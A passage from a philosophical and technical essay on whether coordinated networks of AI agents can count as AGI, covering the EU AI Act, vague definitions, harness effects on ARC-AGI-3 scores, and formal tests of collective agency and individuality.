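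The burden of proof can fall on opposite sides for the same network, depending on the decision. A safety team deciding what to test should include networks even if they probably aren't generally intelligent, because an unnecessary test usually does much less harm than a missed danger. A company deciding whether to announce an AGI should have to show that the network works as one system and does most of the work itself, because waiting for better evidence usually does little harm.

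There was a similar difference in the ulcer case. Dare and Kingsbury mention that acid-reducing drugs healed most ulcers with few side effects, while the first widely used antibiotic treatment had more side effects. It may have been reasonable to demand strong evidence before changing the treatment, even though it was unreasonable to dismiss the bacterial theory.

The cost argument supports precautions, but it doesn't show that networks should count as AGI. Someone who reserves the term for single systems can still want regulators to watch networks closely. Tomašev and colleagues think their proposed safeguards could be useful well before a network reaches AGI. The definition affects safety mainly when a law or a company's safety policy applies only to something called AGI, or when people use the term to decide what to worry about.

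### What the EU AI Act regulates

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a useful test because it has to specify who must do what. It doesn't use the term AGI. Its main duties concern AI systems and general-purpose AI models, which are models that can perform a wide range of tasks. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to fall under these extra duties if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. If ten specialized models each took 2 × 10²⁴, none would reach the threshold, even though their total is twice that amount, because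 the Act doesn't add them up. The European Commission can designate a model on other grounds, including which tools it can use, but the designation would still apply to a model rather than a group of models.

For AI systems, many of the Act's duties depend on the intended use. Software that filters job applications generally counts as high-risk, so its provider has to manage the risks and make human oversight possible. The Act defines an AI system broadly enough to cover several agents that one company sells as a single product. If a company sold a team of agents that read applications, compared candidates and recommended whom to hire, it couldn't avoid these duties by pointing out that no single agent did the whole job.

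It would be different if agents from five companies found one another online and began to work together. Each company would still be responsible for its own model or system, and the businesses using them might have duties too. But the network would have no obvious provider, and the Act has no separate category for a group of independently supplied systems. The provider of a high-risk system must have written agreements with the suppliers of its components, but this requirement assumes somebody is putting the components together.

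So the Act can treat a group as one system when a company supplies it as one, whether or not the group has a mind. But it leaves a gap for the kind of network that most worries Tomašev and colleagues, one that nobody planned. Calling such a network AGI wouldn't close the gap, because no duty in the Act depends on that term. Lawmakers would have to decide who is responsible for the network and what that person or company must do.

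## Whether a definition needs a clear boundary

Lawmakers can leave the term AGI out of a law, as the EU did, but anyone who uses the term has to decide what it covers. Critics of inclusive definitions object that the term becomes meaningless if any coordinated network can qualify. This objection doesn't depend on whether groups have minds, and some people who want the definition to include groups share the concern.

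### Does everything count?

Almost everything people do today depends on some coordinated network, such as an airline, a hospital or the postal service. If all of these may count as generally intelligent, the term excludes hardly anything. Nobody could test whether a network is generally intelligent either, because whenever one network failed, a supporter could credit the intelligence to a larger network around it. Companies and forecasters also use "AGI" for something that will arrive at a particular time, but if a network gains a few agents each day, there may be no date on which it becomes AGI.

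Some supporters of counting groups reply that their definition is functional, so a system only has to be able to adapt to new situations and solve problems in many domains. They add that we already judge companies and governments by what they do, without asking for proof of an inner life.

Calling a definition "functional" is a good answer to someone who thinks that AGI must be conscious, but it doesn't settle the critic's question about which networks don't count. A functional definition that requires only adapting and solving problems would include the postal service. One that requires a network to do most cognitive tasks as well as a typical adult, without people supplying the difficult part, would exclude the postal service and perhaps every network of AI agents now running. The supporters' reply therefore works only if they also commit to a demanding standard.

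The complaint about testing holds for claims like "AGI already exists somewhere among the world's AI agents", which no number of failed tests can refute because there is always another combination of agents to try. But a test could refute a more specific claim, such as "These 400 agents can do these tasks this week". Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that claims of AGI are "not false but undefined" unless they specify the tasks, how often each kind comes up, a measure of success and a budget of resources such as computing, time and calls to tools. He, like Legg and Hutter, treats an agent as a rule for choosing actions, so a claim about a network can meet these requirements as well as a claim about a single model can. Claims about a single model can also fail to meet them. As the AGI Society notes, researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI of any kind.

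The complaint about events is harder to answer, because a network that grows slowly might become general without anyone being able to say when. The term can still be useful, just as historians need a name for the Industrial Revolution even though they can't date its start to a particular year. How much the missing date matters depends on what people use the term for.

### Fuzzy edges and wide classes

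The objection combines two complaints. One is that the definition has a vague boundary, which leaves some cases undecided. The other is that the definition is too broad and includes things it should exclude.

A concept can be vague without being too broad, and vice versa. "Very tall man" is vague because nobody can say exactly what height it starts at, but it isn't too broad, because it clearly excludes most men. If someone defined a heavy object as anything that weighs more than a gram, the boundary would be precise, but the definition would be useless for warning people about back injuries because it would count a grape as heavy.

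A definition of AGI can be too broad or too vague. "Any two AI programs that exchange messages" has a fairly clear boundary but includes far too much. "A network that does most cognitive tasks with very little human help" is vague because it doesn't specify how little, but it is so narrow that it may not include anything. Replacing "very little" with "less than ten minutes a day" would make the second definition more precise. More precision wouldn't fix the first, because its standard is too low.

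### Frege, Wittgenstein and Waismann

In the second volume of his *Grundgesetze der Arithmetik* (1903), the logician Gottlob Frege demanded that the definition of a concept determine, for every object, whether the object falls under it. He compared concepts to areas on a plane, and argued that a concept without a sharp boundary isn't really a concept, just as an area without one isn't really an area. He doubted that the question "Are we still Christians?" makes sense unless it is settled who counts as a Christian, and he would presumably have said the same of "Has AGI arrived?"

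Frege was this strict because he wanted to derive arithmetic from logic. His proofs relied on the principle that every object either falls under a concept or doesn't, so a single undecided case could invalidate a proof.

Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that most concepts work well without a clear boundary. If someone points to a spot and says "Stand roughly there", the instruction is clear enough even though no one has drawn a line on the ground. A blurred photograph is still a picture of someone, and sometimes a blurred picture is what we need. People can also draw a sharp boundary for a special purpose. Someone might define a pace as exactly 75 centimeters, but people measured distances in paces before they had that definition.

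Friedrich Waismann's paper "Verifiability" (1945) describes a further problem. Suppose a creature looks and behaves like a cat but then grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after it dies. Our rules for using the word "cat" don't settle whether it is one, because nobody expected such a case. Waismann called this "open texture" and distinguished it from ordinary vagueness. More exact rules can remove the vagueness of "tall", but no set of rules can cover everything that might turn up.

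The term "intelligent system" seems vague because how much human help a network may receive is a matter of degree, though anyone can choose a limit. It also seems open-textured, meaning that its established use doesn't cover every new case. People learned to talk about intelligence from humans and other animals, each with one body and one memory. They never had to decide what to say about something that can split into sixteen copies and then combine what the copies have learned. Neither side can therefore appeal to established use to settle whether that is one intelligence or sixteen.

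Wittgenstein's reply addresses the complaint that a definition is vague, but not the complaint that it is too broad. "Stand roughly there" works because it rules out most of the room. If the speaker gestured at the whole building, the instruction would fail even with a charitable listener.

### When a sharp line is necessary

People need a clear boundary when they have to make a yes-or-no decision and might otherwise fight about it. In many countries, for example, people can vote from their 18th birthday, although they are hardly more mature than they were the day before. Without a fixed age, officials would have to judge each voter's maturity.

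OpenAI's agreement with its investor Microsoft needed a clear boundary for AGI because some of Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had reached it. In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had tied the term to AI systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits, which replaced a fuzzy concept with a number. In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

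Profit is easier to check than general intelligence, but it measures something else. A narrow system that designed excellent drugs might earn $100 billion, while a general one that its owner gave away would earn nothing. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations has a similar weakness, as the case of ten smaller models showed. A definition with a sharp boundary often has to rely on something easy to measure, which may differ from what people care about.

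A pass mark on a test of general ability is a more relevant example, but it can be fragile. Suppose an AGI must succeed at 95% of tasks, and one system can do everything except tax returns. The same system passes if tax returns make up 5% of the test and fails if they make up 6%. Majumdar argues more generally that tiny changes in the mix of tasks can take away a system's status as an AGI. Whoever sets a pass mark therefore has to specify the mix of tasks as well, and shouldn't give much weight to a narrow pass or fail.

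A researcher studying how a network behaves doesn't need a clear boundary, and neither does a safety team deciding what to test. If the team learns that a network can run a chemistry laboratory for a week without help, it has the information it needs, whether the network falls just inside or just outside a definition of general intelligence.

### From a notebook to the internet

Philosophers who study the extended mind have also struggled to keep their definition from including too much. If Otto's notebook counts as part of his memory, the library he visits might count too, and so might the whole internet. Rupert argued in 2004 that a generous view of the mind would imply that nearly every adult already knew the phone numbers of countless strangers, because anyone with a phone could get a listed number from directory assistance. Critics call this problem "cognitive bloat".

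Clark and Chalmers had proposed four conditions that the notebook meets:

1. Otto always has it with him and regularly uses it.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He automatically trusts what he finds there.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

The library fails the first two conditions. A search engine on a phone that Otto always carries is a harder case, because it meets the first two and, if Otto is a trusting person, the third. Only the fourth clearly excludes it, since he has never seen most of what it could show him. But Clark and Chalmers were least sure of the fourth condition, because people can acquire ordinary beliefs without consciously accepting them, for instance through subliminal perception.

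The first two conditions apply reasonably well to groups. The bearing takers are on the bridge whenever the plotter needs them, and their reports arrive within seconds. A market in which different agents are available each week meets the conditions less well. The conditions would exclude some networks, but they wouldn't exclude the charts, which are also always at hand.

The third condition, automatic trust, doesn't suit groups. A good navigation team takes a third bearing to catch mistakes in the first two. Likewise, AI agents that check one another's work are better than agents that accept everything they receive. Requiring automatic trust would exclude these careful groups while admitting gullible ones.

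Under the fourth condition, what belongs to Otto's mind depends on what Otto has accepted, but a group may have no central person to do the accepting. Clark and Chalmers did think that another person could serve the same function as the notebook, for example in an unusually interdependent couple. But on their view, if Otto's wife remembers addresses for him, her memory becomes part of his mind. It doesn't follow that the couple has a mind of its own. Supporters of counting groups need some other way to limit what counts as part of a mind, such as how strongly the members depend on one another.

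### Which Astra scored 99.9%?

People who reserve AGI for single systems may think that they avoid these problems. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest otherwise.

The test scores how efficiently a player learns as well as whether it wins. For each level, the scorers divide the number of actions a typical successful human needed by the number the AI needed, and square the result. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human gets a quarter of the credit. Forgetting a rule can therefore lower the score, because the player may waste moves working it out again.

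A game consists of many separate requests to the model, each with a new picture of the board. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes tests of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasons privately before each move. The harness discarded this reasoning after each move, so Sol received a record of its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

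OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the private reasoning and used compaction, which summarizes a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. (The 7.8% that people often set beside the higher figure wasn't a score on those games, so it exaggerates the effect.)

Astra's two harnesses differ in much the same way. ARC Prize found that in the standard harness, Astra invented a shorthand for its notes, such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" for the player's position, load and direction. The Provider Adapter harness keeps Astra's reasoning and also uses compaction.

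ARC Prize ran Astra in both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two famous scores come from different rows. At the same maximum effort, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%. The small differences in the right-hand column may be chance, since ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, but the gap between the columns is far too large to be chance. Maximum reasoning effort didn't make up for losing earlier thoughts in the first harness, where Astra scored 34 points lower than it did with no reasoning effort in the second, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points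 out.

Both scores measure the model together with its harness, because a model with no harness can't see the board or make a move. Astra scored 62.7% with its own visible notes and 99.9% with OpenAI's memory management. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) observe that people read such a score as a fact about the model, about progress in the field or about the whole agent (the model plus its harness). They argue that only the last reading is well defined. The standard harness is still useful because it gives models from different companies the same conditions.

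TNW is right that an assembled system scored 99.9%, but its claim that the product on sale is a model is doubtful. TNW also reports that any developer can use the same features, and OpenAI says it uses both settings in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, so customers can buy the assembled system.

I would credit Astra with the higher score, as long as "Astra" means the model with a working memory. The second harness lets it keep its earlier thinking but gives it no hints about the games. The standard harness repeatedly erases that thinking, so Astra is more like Otto, who must write down whatever he will need later. We don't usually measure what people can learn under that condition.

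Some harnesses add much more. ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers built harnesses for three of the public games and then tried them on the rest. One harness raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the model scored 0.0% on another with or without it. The paper concludes that the right handcrafted strategy can win a game without making the system any better at unfamiliar ones. The people who devised the strategy deserve part of the credit for the 97.1% score.

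A harness usually matters less than it did for Astra. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran models in seven harnesses. On general tasks, nine of the models had best and worst scores 5.0 to 9.5 points apart, though Qwen's were 39.2 points apart. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found that changing the harness did not change the ranking of three models on long AI research tasks. But Zhang and colleagues cite a software engineering test in which adding a single search agent to the same setup reversed the ranking of two models. A definition that covers only single systems would have to specify whether that search agent was part of the system.

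The line between model and harness also moves. ARC Prize's paper describes an official leaderboard that gave models no tools but accepted any they might use behind their developer's interface, because outsiders can't see what happens there. ARC Prize also expected the best harness ideas to move behind that interface. Asking a model to reason step by step began as an outside technique, and OpenAI later built such reasoning into its o1 model. Under this rule, an ability that belonged to the harness can count as the model's once a company moves the code behind its interface.

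### One model, sixteen agents

The harness in Astra's case contained no other intelligent system. Companies now sell products in which one model runs as several agents. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Multi-agent*, a root agent can respond to a single request by creating a tree of subagents that use the same model. The subagents work in parallel and exchange messages, and the root agent writes the one reply the customer sees. The "ultra" setting in ChatGPT works this way, with four agents by default.

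xAI's Grok 4.20 has a version that Cloudflare's *Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent* describes as a "multi-agent model". OpenRouter, which sells access to it, lists four agents at low or medium reasoning effort and 16 at high. With Astra, raising the effort makes one model think more. Here the same setting adds twelve agents, and a customer who looked only at the answers might not be able to tell the difference.

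Whether the copies together have an ability that one copy lacks depends on how they choose an answer. Suppose one copy solves a certain kind of problem 30% of the time, and 16 copies try independently. The probability that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.7^{16} \approx 0.997$$

The group succeeds 99.7% of the time if the root agent can recognize the correct solution, but still only 30% of the time if it picks one at random. If a researcher looks through all 16 answers and keeps the correct one, the researcher has supplied part of the ability. A fair test therefore has to require the group to give one answer before anyone marks it.

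Moonshot went further with Kimi K2.5 by training the model to organize a group. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes creating a subagent as one of the actions the model can choose, and the model reportedly manages up to 100 of them. Creating a subagent is then an action of the model, much like writing a note, but the result can be a group of a hundred agents.

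Someone who wants AGI to mean a single system could count everything that runs on one trained model as one system. This rule would include Kimi and its subagents but exclude a pair of different models, even if the pair worked together more closely than Kimi's hundred copies did. Counting only one running copy would exclude ChatGPT's "ultra" setting, although its users see a single assistant. Counting whatever answers a request would be the easiest rule to apply. Its boundary would be clear, but it would admit the patchwork it was meant to exclude, because a company could put a thousand different specialists behind one interface and call them a single system.

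## Tests for when many agents count as one system

Researchers have proposed tests for whether several agents work as one system. Some compare what a group achieves with what its members achieve alone, while others look for signs that the group acts or persists as a unit. These tests are better than checking for a shared interface, which shows only that a company sells the agents as one product.

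### Better than the best member

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, needed a precise definition of collective intelligence to study MoltBook, a social network for AI agents. On their definition, a group of n agents shows collective intelligence on a task x when

$$g(f_1, \dots, f_n, \mathcal{I}) > \max_i f_i(x)$$

- fᵢ(x) is what agent i produces on the task when it works alone.
- 𝓘 is the interaction structure, which covers who reads and answers whom.
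- g is what the group produces.

The group has to beat its best member. A quiz team that beats its average player might still have done better by letting its best player answer everything. The definition requires a common scale for scoring individuals and groups, but it doesn't require the members to have any particular abilities.

The formula includes the interaction structure because better members, or more of them, don't guarantee a better group. Agents that never read one another's work are equivalent to n separate agents, however good each one is. Li and colleagues therefore test whether discussion improves the solutions to hard problems, whether agents combine information from several others, and whether they respond to one another at all. Each of these requires the next, and MoltBook's agents largely failed all three tests.

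The definition also requires the group to succeed "without a predefined interaction hierarchy or protocol", a condition that isn't in the formula. This suits a study of whether collective intelligence arises spontaneously, but it would exclude a ship's navigation team, which follows Navy procedures. Li and colleagues describe the collective intelligence of earlier, carefully designed systems as "engineered", so the condition seems to concern where collective intelligence comes from rather than what it is.

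Even without that condition, the verdict on a group can depend on whether the comparison is made task by task or over many tasks. With a perfect router, the team of specialists in law, chemistry and music only equals its best member on any one task, since each specialist already scores 0.9 in its own domain. But the team also averages 0.9 over the three domains, while each specialist averages about 0.37. The two comparisons differ in the order of averaging and choosing the best:

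$$\max_i \frac{1}{3}\sum_x f_i(x) \approx 0.37 \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{3}\sum_x \max_i f_i(x) = 0.9$$

On the left, someone chooses one specialist to use for every domain. On the right, someone chooses the best specialist for each domain, which is all a perfect router does. A team that scores between 0.37 and 0.9 may owe its whole advantage to good choices about which specialist handles each domain. To score above 0.9, the specialists would have to do more than take turns, for example by correcting one another's mistakes.

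A group can also outperform a single agent because it has more resources. Sixteen copies of a model can make sixteen attempts at a problem, so they should be compared with a single copy that also gets sixteen attempts and chooses among them in the same way.

Testing whether a group outperforms its best member measures what the group gains by working together, not how capable it is. Three beginners who solve an easy puzzle together pass the test if none of them could solve it alone. If a network of agents recruited an AGI that was best at every task, the network might stop passing even though it could now do more.

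### What DeepMind would look for

To recognize a patchwork AGI, Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for a network of agents that routinely solves tasks no member can solve alone, in enough cognitive domains to meet a threshold for general intelligence. They don't specify the threshold.

In practice, they would monitor how complex a task the most capable groups of agents can handle and how often new collaborations produce new kinds of ability. They would also watch for stable groups of agents that exchange a lot of information, which might become lasting "intelligence cores". Since a network might become general gradually, they think observers may need to follow trends as well as thresholds.

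The recognition test's requirement that no member can solve the tasks alone conflicts with part of the paper's description of a patchwork, in which agents send each task to whichever agent is best at it. Suppose 1,000 specialists did this and together covered everything people routinely do. The network would meet the paper's definition of AGI, although none of its members would. But it would fail the recognition test, because for each task there would be a member that could do it alone.

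This matters more to someone writing a definition than to a safety team, which could find each of these abilities by testing the specialists separately. A definition of patchwork AGI that excluded this network would leave out the simplest example.

One solution is to use larger tasks, such as developing a drug, for which the specialists would have to combine their work. The DeepMind test would then detect real cooperation, but the result would depend on how large the tester made each task.

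A stable connection between systems isn't evidence of ability. Two data centers that constantly copy each other's files have a stable connection and exchange a lot of information, but nobody would call them an intelligence core. Cooperation also doesn't require lasting members. A root agent may create subagents for a single request and discard them once it has the answer.

### Five conditions for a general system

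Some supporters of counting groups propose a longer list, on which a distributed system is generally intelligent if it has five properties:

1. **Persistence.** It keeps its goals over time, even when parts of it restart, and people don't have to keep restating them.
2. **Changing roles.** It divides the work differently when circumstances change.
3. **New tools.** It finds, evaluates and adopts tools that nobody built into it.
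4. **Error correction.** It notices its failures, works out what caused them and changes its strategy.
5. **Transfer.** It solves problems beyond those its parts were trained or designed for.

These conditions clearly exclude the three specialists, because their router always sends legal questions to the same one. A navigation team fits them better. Hutchins describes a crew that lost its main gyrocompass while entering harbor and had to do extra calculations for every bearing. Over dozens of bearings, the crew settled into a new division of labor that nobody had planned.

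The list doesn't include a standard of performance, however. A family restaurant with terrible food could arguably meet all five conditions. It may survive changes of staff, put the waiter in the kitchen when the cook is ill, adopt a booking app, revise its menu after bad reviews and start catering weddings.

The restaurant's owner may also be responsible for all of this. Similarly, a network of agents might meet the conditions only because one orchestrator assigns the roles, finds the tools and diagnoses the failures. The orchestrator would then be the general system, and the other agents its tools. The transfer condition is meant to prevent this by requiring the system to do more than its parts were designed to do. But developers design language models to attempt almost anything, so it is hard to say what would count as more.

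### One goal or several

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, count a group as one agent when treating it as a single decision-maker with a goal correctly predicts its behavior, including after someone changes its circumstances. Their test doesn't measure the group's ability. Unlike List and Pettit's account of group agents, it doesn't require the group to represent the world or have any other internal states.

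The formal version compares two models of the same situation. The detailed model M contains a decision for each member, and the simple model M* replaces those decisions with a single one. The single decision-maker has to be rational, which usually means that in all circumstances c its policy s gives the highest expected value of some utility function U:

$$s \in \arg\max_{s'} \; \mathbb{E}_{s',c}[U]$$

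The simple model also has to agree with the detailed one. In slightly simplified notation, this means that for every change y that the comparison covers,

$$P_{M,\,y}\big(\tau(V)\big) = P_{M^*,\,\omega(y)}\big(V^*\big)$$

V and V* are the variables of the two models, such as the decisions and their results. The function τ translates values in the detailed model into values in the simple one, and ω does the same for changes. P is the set of predictions, because a model may allow more than one outcome. The equation requires that making a change in the detailed model and then simplifying the result gives the same predictions as simplifying the change first and then using the simple model.

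If an agent's utility could be constant, anything would count as an agent, because all behavior would be equally good. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behavior differs in at least some circumstances.

One of their examples has two agents with the same goal. Suppose that two programming agents each have to choose between an old and a new file format, and both want the total benefit to be as high as possible:

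| | Second agent: old | Second agent: new |
|---|---|---|
| First agent: old | 1 | 0 |
| First agent: new | 0 | 2 |

A single decision-maker would choose the new format for both. Two separate agents might do the same, but they might also keep the old one, since an agent that switched alone would reduce the benefit from 1 to 0. The detailed model therefore allows two outcomes and the simple model only one. The equation doesn't hold, so the pair isn't a collective agent, even though both agents want the same thing. If each chose on the correct assumption that the other would adapt, both would choose the new format and the pair would pass the test.

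Agents with different goals can also pass. In a common design for AI that learns from rewards, an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor tries to get a high prediction from the critic, and the critic tries to predict accurately, so neither aims at the reward itself. Yet together they do what a single agent that wanted the reward would do. If one action brings a reward 30% of the time and another 80%, the critic learns this and the actor chooses the second action. If the first action's rate then rises to 90%, the critic changes its predictions and the actor switches. Modeling the pair as a single agent leaves out the critic, however, so it doesn't predict what would happen if someone tampered with the critic's predictions.

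Real groups will rarely fit the simple model exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measure how well it fits. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country would pollute. After changing the citizens' preferences, they predicted the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent, and compared the errors with those of a baseline that predicted no change. With a voting system that uses payments to encourage honesty, the single-agent model's errors were 95% smaller than the baseline's. With median voting, they were 88.6% smaller. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, they were 9.3% larger, partly because nobody can predict a random choice. How closely the same citizens resemble a single agent can therefore depend on how they vote.

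The test works less well for people who have nothing to do with one another. Suppose Ann in Leeds prefers tea to coffee, and Ben in Lima prefers the bus to walking. An imaginary agent who made both choices to maximize their combined satisfaction would choose tea and the bus. If the fare doubled and Ben decided to walk, the imaginary agent would choose walking too. This simple model predicts their choices correctly every time, so the formal conditions count Ann and Ben as a collective agent although they have never met. Jørgensen and colleagues prove a result that rules out some groups, but it applies, roughly, only when the members' behavior doesn't respond to changes at all. To exclude Ann and Ben, the test would also have to require that the members' choices depend on one another.

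### Carrying information forward

Biologists have a similar problem with ant colonies, which behave in some ways like one animal and in others like thousands. *The information theory of individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2020) proposes that an individual is a collection of parts that carries information from its past into its future. This definition is meant to identify individuals without relying on features such as cell membranes or reproduction.

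To apply this, one divides everything into a system S and its environment E, and asks how well their present states predict the system's next state. The tool is mutual information, I(X; Y), the number of bits that knowing X provides about Y. A vertical bar means "given that we already know". Krakauer and colleagues define three measures:

- **Organismal individuality**, I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ), is how much the system's present state reveals about its next state.
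- **Colonial individuality**, I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ | Eₙ), is how much the system's present state adds if we already know the environment's.
- **Environmental determination**, I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ | Sₙ), is how much the environment's present state adds if we already know the system's.

Suppose two agents each hold a note with a random "yes" or "no" on it, which is one bit of information, and they swap notes every minute. Neither agent's present note helps predict its own next note, so each agent has an organismal individuality of 0 bits. But the two notes together determine the pair's next state, so the pair scores 2 bits.

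Now suppose two agents never meet and each keeps its own note. Each scores 1 bit, and the pair again scores 2 bits. A high group score therefore doesn't show that the group is a unit. One also has to subtract the members' own scores, which leaves 2 bits for the agents that swap notes and 0 bits for the agents that never meet.

Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness. Their measures of organismal and colonial individuality never fall as the system grows, so they can't show where it ends without some penalty for size. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* gives a stricter version of the test, in which an individual predicts its own future better than any of its parts does, and adding anything else makes the prediction worse. This version provides a boundary only if the measure of prediction can get worse as the system grows.

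Finding the boundary could also take a lot of work. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* points out that there are 2ⁿ − 2 ways to split n variables into a system and an environment. For 20 agents with one variable each, that is more than a million.

Copies of one model present another difficulty, because exact copies have the same contents. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, argues that one can tell copies apart only by changing one and seeing what happens to the other. He developed this idea for cellular automata, which are grids of cells that follow fixed rules, but it also applies to AI agents. If someone gives a false fact to a copy that serves one customer, a copy that serves another customer will normally carry on as before, so the two are separate. If the copies report to the same orchestrator, the false fact may soon affect what all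 of them do. By this standard, copies form one system to the extent that such changes spread among them.

### Markov blankets

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates some variables from others. Once we know the state of the blanket, the inside reveals nothing more about the outside:

$$P(\text{inside}, \text{outside} \mid \text{blanket}) = P(\text{inside} \mid \text{blanket}) \times P(\text{outside} \mid \text{blanket})$$

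On a ship's bridge, a crew member reports the bearing of a lighthouse, and the plotter uses it to draw a line on the chart. Once we know the reported bearing, the lighthouse's true direction doesn't help us predict where the line will go.

A Markov blanket is a concept from statistics that supporters of the free-energy principle, a theory of how living things maintain themselves, use to define the boundary between an agent and its environment. It seems to offer the mathematical boundary that a definition of collective AGI needs, one that could surround a cell, a person or a network.

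Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2020) object in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that this use confuses two ideas. A "Pearl blanket", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a feature of a statistical model. Research supports using Pearl blankets, but they can't settle much in philosophy. A "Friston blanket", named after the neuroscientist Karl Friston, is supposed to be a real boundary. It could settle more, but only with strong theoretical assumptions. Baltieri (2021), one of the paper's four authors, writes in a summary with the same title that conclusions about what really exists need additional metaphysical premises.

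Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, agree that it is dangerous to draw conclusions about the world from a blanket that is only a modeling tool. But they think that the two interpretations of a blanket, as a modeling tool and as a real boundary, lie on a continuum.

The ship's bridge illustrates the problem for either interpretation. The plotter's blanket consists of the reports that come in and the lines that go out. The whole team and the ship have blankets too. We can't decide which of the three to call the navigator just by finding their blankets, so someone who wants to count the team but not the plotter needs another reason.

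### Five cases

The table applies the tests to typical versions of five cases. It leaves out Markov blankets because one could draw a blanket around any of these cases.

| Case | Beats its best member? | Meets the DeepMind criteria? | Meets the five conditions? | Acts as one agent? | Carries information forward as a group? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation team | Probably on speed, perhaps not on accuracy | No, too narrow | Some, such as changing roles | Largely, when it works well | Yes, through the chart and the crew's reports |
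| Market | Yes, if prices combine what traders know | No, too narrow | Some, but it has no lasting goal | Only under ideal conditions | Yes, but its boundary is unclear |
| Three specialists and a router | Not on any one task, but yes on average | No, some member can do each task | No | Only if the router adapts when the specialists change | No, if it handles each request separately |
| Many copies and an orchestrator | Depends on how they choose an answer | Only if they solve new tasks together in enough domains | Possibly, through the orchestrator | Probably, if they follow one plan | Yes, while they share information |
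| People who never interact | No, they produce nothing as a group | No | Not as a group | Yes, by the formal conditions alone | No, once we subtract what each person carries |

No case passes every test, and only the strangers clearly have no connection to one another. They still count as one system under the causal account, so that account needs the extra condition that members' choices depend on one another.

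### Ability, generality and unity

Much of the disagreement in the table arises because the tests measure different things. Beating the best member tests ability, but only the ability that cooperation adds. Transfer and a wide range of domains are signs of generality. The causal account and the information-theoretic measures test for unity, as do persistence and stable connections to some extent. Tomašev and colleagues come closest to covering all three, but they treat stable connections as something to monitor and don't require them.

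A definition of collective AGI needs criteria for unity, generality and ability. Without unity, it would include a million strangers who could between them do almost any cognitive task but have never worked together. Without generality, it would include a navigation team, which does only one kind of work. Without a standard of ability, it would include a network of agents that constantly reorganizes itself and takes on every kind of work but gets most of that work wrong.

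The definition can hold a group to the same standard of ability and generality as a single system, such as matching the median adult on most cognitive tasks. The group doesn't also have to beat its best member. That comparison only distinguishes a patchwork AGI from a network that contains an AGI, and it does this better when it covers many tasks. In a patchwork, no member meets the standard across the full range of tasks, even if each task has some member that is good enough at it.

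Whether a network of agents counts as one system needs a separate test. One possibility is to give the network tasks in many domains, accept one answer to each, and then repeat the test with communication between the members blocked. If the answers are just as good, the members weren't working together in a way that improved them. A million strangers would fail because they have no way to agree on an answer.

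The three specialists would pass this test, since they get no tasks if the router can't reach them. If they covered most cognitive tasks instead of just three domains, they would be a patchwork AGI, though one with very little unity. Anyone who wants more unity can require the members to use one another's work, and test for this with tasks such as the patent dispute over a new drug.

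## Evidence of general ability in groups of people and of AI agents

Whether any existing group has general ability is partly an empirical question. If a group's ability is general, success at one kind of task should go with success at very different ones. If the ability belongs to the group, its members' separate abilities shouldn't fully explain the results. Psychologists have tested small teams of people for both patterns since 2010. Experiments on teams of AI agents are newer, and most test only whether a team does better than one agent.

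### What a general factor is

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman tried to explain why pupils who did well in one school subject usually did well in others. He proposed that a single quantity, the general factor or *g*, contributes to performance in all of them. In its simplest form, the idea is

$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j\, g_i + e_{ij}$$

- xᵢⱼ is person i's score on test j.
- gᵢ is that person's general factor.
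- λⱼ (lambda) is the test's loading, which is how strongly scores on the test depend on the general factor.
- eᵢⱼ is everything else, such as special talent for that test, or luck.

Researchers infer g rather than observing it directly. They give many people many tests, calculate how strongly the scores correlate, and use factor analysis to find the one quantity that best accounts for the correlations.

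They usually report the percentage of the variation in scores that the first factor explains, which is easy to misread. If n tests all correlate with one another at r, the first factor (strictly, the first principal component) explains a share of

$$\frac{1 + (n-1)\,r}{n}$$

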